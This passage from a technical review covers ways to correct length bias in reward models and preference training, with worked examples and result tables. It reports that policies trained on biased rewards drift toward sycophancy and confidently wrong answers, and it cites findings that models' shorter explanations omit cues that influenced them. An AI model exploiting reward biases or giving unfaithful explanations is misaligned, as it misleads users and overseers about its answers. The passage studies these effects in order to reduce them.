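Training fits the sum of $r_L$ and $r_Q$ to the raters' choices, while pushing $r_L$ to correlate with length and $r_Q$ not to. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone. In Bu and colleagues' tests, this method was weakest on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer.

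A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, take a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored and fit a smooth curve $\hat r$ of score against length. At each length, the curve comes from a small regression that gives answers of similar length the most weight. The corrected difference between two answers of lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$ is

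$$\big(r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big) - \big(\hat r(c_1) - \hat r(c_2)\big)$$

Here is the subtraction for the two answers about swimming after cataract surgery, with invented scores:

| | 300-word answer | 90-word answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| Typical score at this length | 1.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Corrected score | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The long answer has the higher raw score, but its lead over the short one is smaller than long answers usually have, so the short answer scores higher after correction.

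The correction raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points, though the worst-affected model lost about 1 point. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues then used the reward model FsfairX to choose training pairs for DPO, with and without the correction. They also tried a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character.

| | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Calibrated reward |
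|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: average length (characters) | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B: length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B: average length (characters) | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B: length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |

The fixed penalty produced most of the improvement. But both corrections did well on a measure that also adjusts for length, so we can learn little from these win rates about requests that needed a long answer.

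The method assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. Suppose that 0.4 of the 0.6 in the table reflects useful content that longer answers tend to include, and only 0.2 is bias. The fair correction would subtract 0.2, and the long answer would still win by 0.1. Huang and colleagues provide a constant for such cases that multiplies the amount to subtract. A value of one third would be right here, but there is no way to work that out from the scores.

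### Editing the reward model itself

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for biases inside the reward model. They measure each answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and number of words shared with the request, then find the neurons whose activity most closely follows each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace the activity of each of those neurons with its median over 500 examples. They aim to estimate what the reward would be if all answers were alike in these five respects.

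Their tests on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, also show a problem with calibration. The table shows how often FsfairX scored the right answer higher than the wrong one.

| Correction | Right answer is more stylish | Wrong answer is more stylish | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
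| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration turned a preference for stylish answers into a preference for plain ones. The overall score, which also includes pairs matched in style, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the reversal.

The neuron method avoided this damage mostly because it changed so little. It altered fewer than one in a thousand of FsfairX's neurons, and FsfairX still chose the longer answer about 63% of the time when it labelled training data. In GRM, a smaller reward model, the method altered 1.7% of the neurons, and the share of longer answers among GRM's choices fell from 55% to 52%. A Llama model trained on those choices beat GPT-4 Turbo in 50.1% of comparisons, up from 47.5% without the intervention. A Llama model trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, 35 times the size of GRM, won 49.6%.

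BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, changes only the reward model's last step, which multiplies a list of internal numbers $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds up the results. An encoder first learns to measure features such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy from $h$. For each feature $a$, the researchers find the direction $C_a$ in which $h$ tends to move when the feature increases, and reduce the weight on that direction:

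$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a} \, C_a$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the reward is three times the first internal number plus the second, and length affects only the first. The edit reduces the weight of 3 to zero when $\lambda = 1$ and to 1.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount. To choose edits for a new dataset, the method needs only the answers and their original scores, not people's preferences.

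Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on the researchers' set of Arena votes in which style favours the rejected answer. The second gain is large but only brings the models to about chance. Both tests contain only pairs in which style favours the worse answer, so they don't measure how the edits affect pairs in which the longer answer is better.

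### Building the correction into DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so developers correct the loss. Let $u$ be the amount by which the policy's implicit reward for the winner exceeds that for the loser. Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(u)$. Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), introduced in 2024, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the winner and the loser in tokens. If the winner is much longer, its length already explains the rater's choice, and the policy learns less from the pair. If the winner is shorter, the policy learns more. At the start of training, $u = 0$ and each pair has the following weight:

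| $\alpha$ | Winner 200 tokens longer | Equal length | Winner 200 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

At the highest setting, which is the published one, the policy learns almost nothing from pairs in which a much longer answer won. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested this setting on the human comparisons in MultiPref, and the model's answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half their length before training. R-DPO has little effect in other setups. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which ran DPO in several rounds, R-DPO shortened answers by only 6%, and a plain length penalty shortened them by 1%.

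Ferrara and colleagues' own method estimates the raters' bias instead of fixing it in advance. The developer names a feature, and the loss for a choice by rater $k$ becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is that rater's bias towards it. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together. For length, the researchers counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. In MultiPref, the long answer won 73% of such comparisons.

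The table shows results for a small model. The last column compares how well the trained policy predicts new human choices when one answer is long versus when neither is. A positive number means the policy relies on length, and a negative number means it leans towards short answers.

| Training | Average length (tokens) | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 289 | – |
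| DPO | 385 | +12.6 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −4.0 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 | +1.9 |
| BA-DPO, separate biases | 335 | +0.1 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the growth in answer length and nearly all of the policy's reliance on length. R-DPO shortened answers more, but it left the policy with a slight bias against length. In an earlier set of runs, the BA-DPO policy predicted only about 52% of human choices with or without a long answer, so this small model had learned hardly anything about quality from these labels.

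Estimating a separate bias for each rater made almost no difference to the trained model, because the policy is trained without rater identities and can absorb only the bias that raters share. The separate estimates are still useful for describing the raters. In a second experiment, the researchers added invented signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters who, on average, preferred names typical of women and of Black Americans. The estimated biases correlated with the simulated ones at 0.95 or higher. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO brought it back to about 55%. A method that gave more weight to groups of raters the model served badly did little, because the bias was shared across groups.

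Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the size of the shared bias can't be determined from the votes. If every rater's $\theta_k$ falls by some amount and the reward for the feature rises by the same amount, the model predicts the same votes. A 73% win rate for long answers could therefore mean that raters are biased, that long answers are better, or any mixture of the two. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it is in the reference model's answers. A developer can set another target, but has to justify it with something other than the votes.

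### When one bias replaces another

Even a correction of the right size may leave the reward biased. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppressing one bias can redirect training towards another. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They tested three penalties, with four training runs for each.

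| | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers that became wrong when the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

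The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice score showed no problem. But with the larger penalty, the model got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Flattery, measured in the last row, didn't clearly change.

Correcting for length could plausibly make answers more confident, because hedging takes words. Suppose confidence and length have a correlation of −0.5 among the reference model's answers. In the earlier example, a length bonus of 0.20 with $\beta = 0.1$ moved length up by two standard deviations, so it would also have moved confidence down by one. If the reward model has a separate bonus of 0.1 for confidence, the two effects on confidence cancel, and nobody notices the second bias. Removing the length bonus then raises confidence by one standard deviation.

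The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the damage itself. Accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only 4, so most of the new overconfidence came from wrong answers, not bolder claims. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores during training. The length penalty was also heavy, at 8 points per 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that invented supporting details raised the same reward model's score by about 2.5 points, which is what a response would gain by being 32 tokens shorter. An excessive penalty might have harmed accuracy without a second bias. The 41% estimate also has a wide range of uncertainty, from 29% to 52%.

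The paper's definition of substitution is also broader than the term suggests. It covers any change in another unwanted feature when quality doesn't improve, even if that feature becomes less common. In the example of harmful substitution that Lamparth and colleagues use to prove their main theorem, removing the length bias also weakens the second bias, and the harm comes entirely from lost quality.

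The theorem proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. The outcome depends on which features occur together in the reference model's own answers, so the same corrected reward model can help one policy and harm another.

Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' calibration by having a small model write 64 answers to each request and using five reward models to pick the best. Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer means comparing answers to the same request, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models tended to give shorter answers higher rewards after calibration. For one of them, the correlation went from +0.09 to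 −0.23. On mathematics problems, calibration instead made those four tend to reward longer answers more, and one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

This can happen because a single curve mixes differences between requests with differences between answers. Suppose requests for recipes get long answers that score about 3, and yes-or-no questions get short answers that score about 1, while length makes no difference within either group. The fitted curve still rises with length, so subtracting it penalises the longer of two equally good recipes. A method from *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with this paper, compared long and short answers to the same request. It did better, improving results on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models.

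Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction on the answers it leads to:

1. Use the corrected reward for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different reference models.
2. Measure true quality, and also length, confidence and sycophancy, before and after the correction.
3. If quality has fallen, try weaker versions of the correction.

None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to pass this check.

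### Whether the newer methods escape

BiasReducer has the best results so far. Liu and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model, each once with the original reward model and once with an edited one. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, found half as much sycophancy with the edited reward and rated quality slightly higher. For the Llama model, the edited reward cut sycophancy by more than two thirds and left quality unchanged. The policies therefore didn't replace length with flattery in these tests. But these measurements don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, where Lamparth and colleagues found the harm.

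Shinoda and colleagues also counted habits other than length after DPO. Trained on GRM's choices, Gemma 2 used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. A length penalty raised this to 0.66 and calibration raised it to 0.62, while the neuron method left it at 0.49. With FsfairX, neither length correction raised it, so the effect isn't general. The neuron method also barely shortened Gemma's answers, so there was little reduction in length for other habits to make up for.

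BA-DPO has the same problem, as Ferrara and colleagues show. When they declared only the gender bias in the signatures, the race bias stayed as strong as under ordinary DPO, and the method removed 28% of the gender bias, compared with 89% when they declared both. The policy had concentrated its signatures on the names of Black women, so the undeclared race bias helped sustain the gender bias.

The strength of the correction also seems to matter. On MultiPref, R-DPO's collapsed answers used Markdown 70% of the time, compared with 62% under DPO. With the gentler correction, the rate was 63%, indistinguishable from DPO's. A bias can also remain after the correction. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes DPO on mathematics problems with a loss that already adjusted for length. Formatting, such as bold text, still made chosen and rejected answers easy to tell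 apart and probably contributed to the poor results.

### Requests that need long answers

Over-correction does most damage where length is useful. Suppose that half of all requests need detail, and each extra standard deviation of length is worth 0.3 to the user. The other half need a short answer, and extra length is worth nothing. Raters add a bias of 0.1 in both cases, so the reward for length is 0.4 on the first kind and 0.1 on the second. A developer who fits one trend to everything gets 0.25 and subtracts it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and reference answers of 200 words, give or take 50, the average lengths after training are:

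| Request | No correction | Ideal | Whole trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs detail | 400 words | 350 words | 275 words |
| Needs a short answer | 250 words | 200 words | 125 words |

The developer subtracted 0.25 to remove a bias of 0.1, so answers that were 50 words too long are now 75 words too short on both kinds of request. A medical answer that is 75 words too short could easily omit a warning.

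Shorter text can also leave out information users would want. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gave models questions with a misleading cue and checked whether their explanations mentioned its influence. In pairs where only one explanation mentioned it, the shorter explanation was the one that omitted it 69–82% of the time, depending on the model.

Subtracting 40% of the trend would give the ideal lengths in the table. Benchmarks are a poor way to find that fraction. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Huang's method scored best on RewardBench when it subtracted about 1.4 times the trend, which would make answers even shorter in this example. Bu and colleagues' method lets the weight on length vary with the request, which would help if users' needs differ this much. But it learns the weight from the same choices, so it can't separate out the 0.1 of the raters'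 preference that is bias.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. To correct for length bias, a developer could have experts mark, in a few hundred answers, the details a user would need, then subtract only the part of the length trend that those details don't explain.
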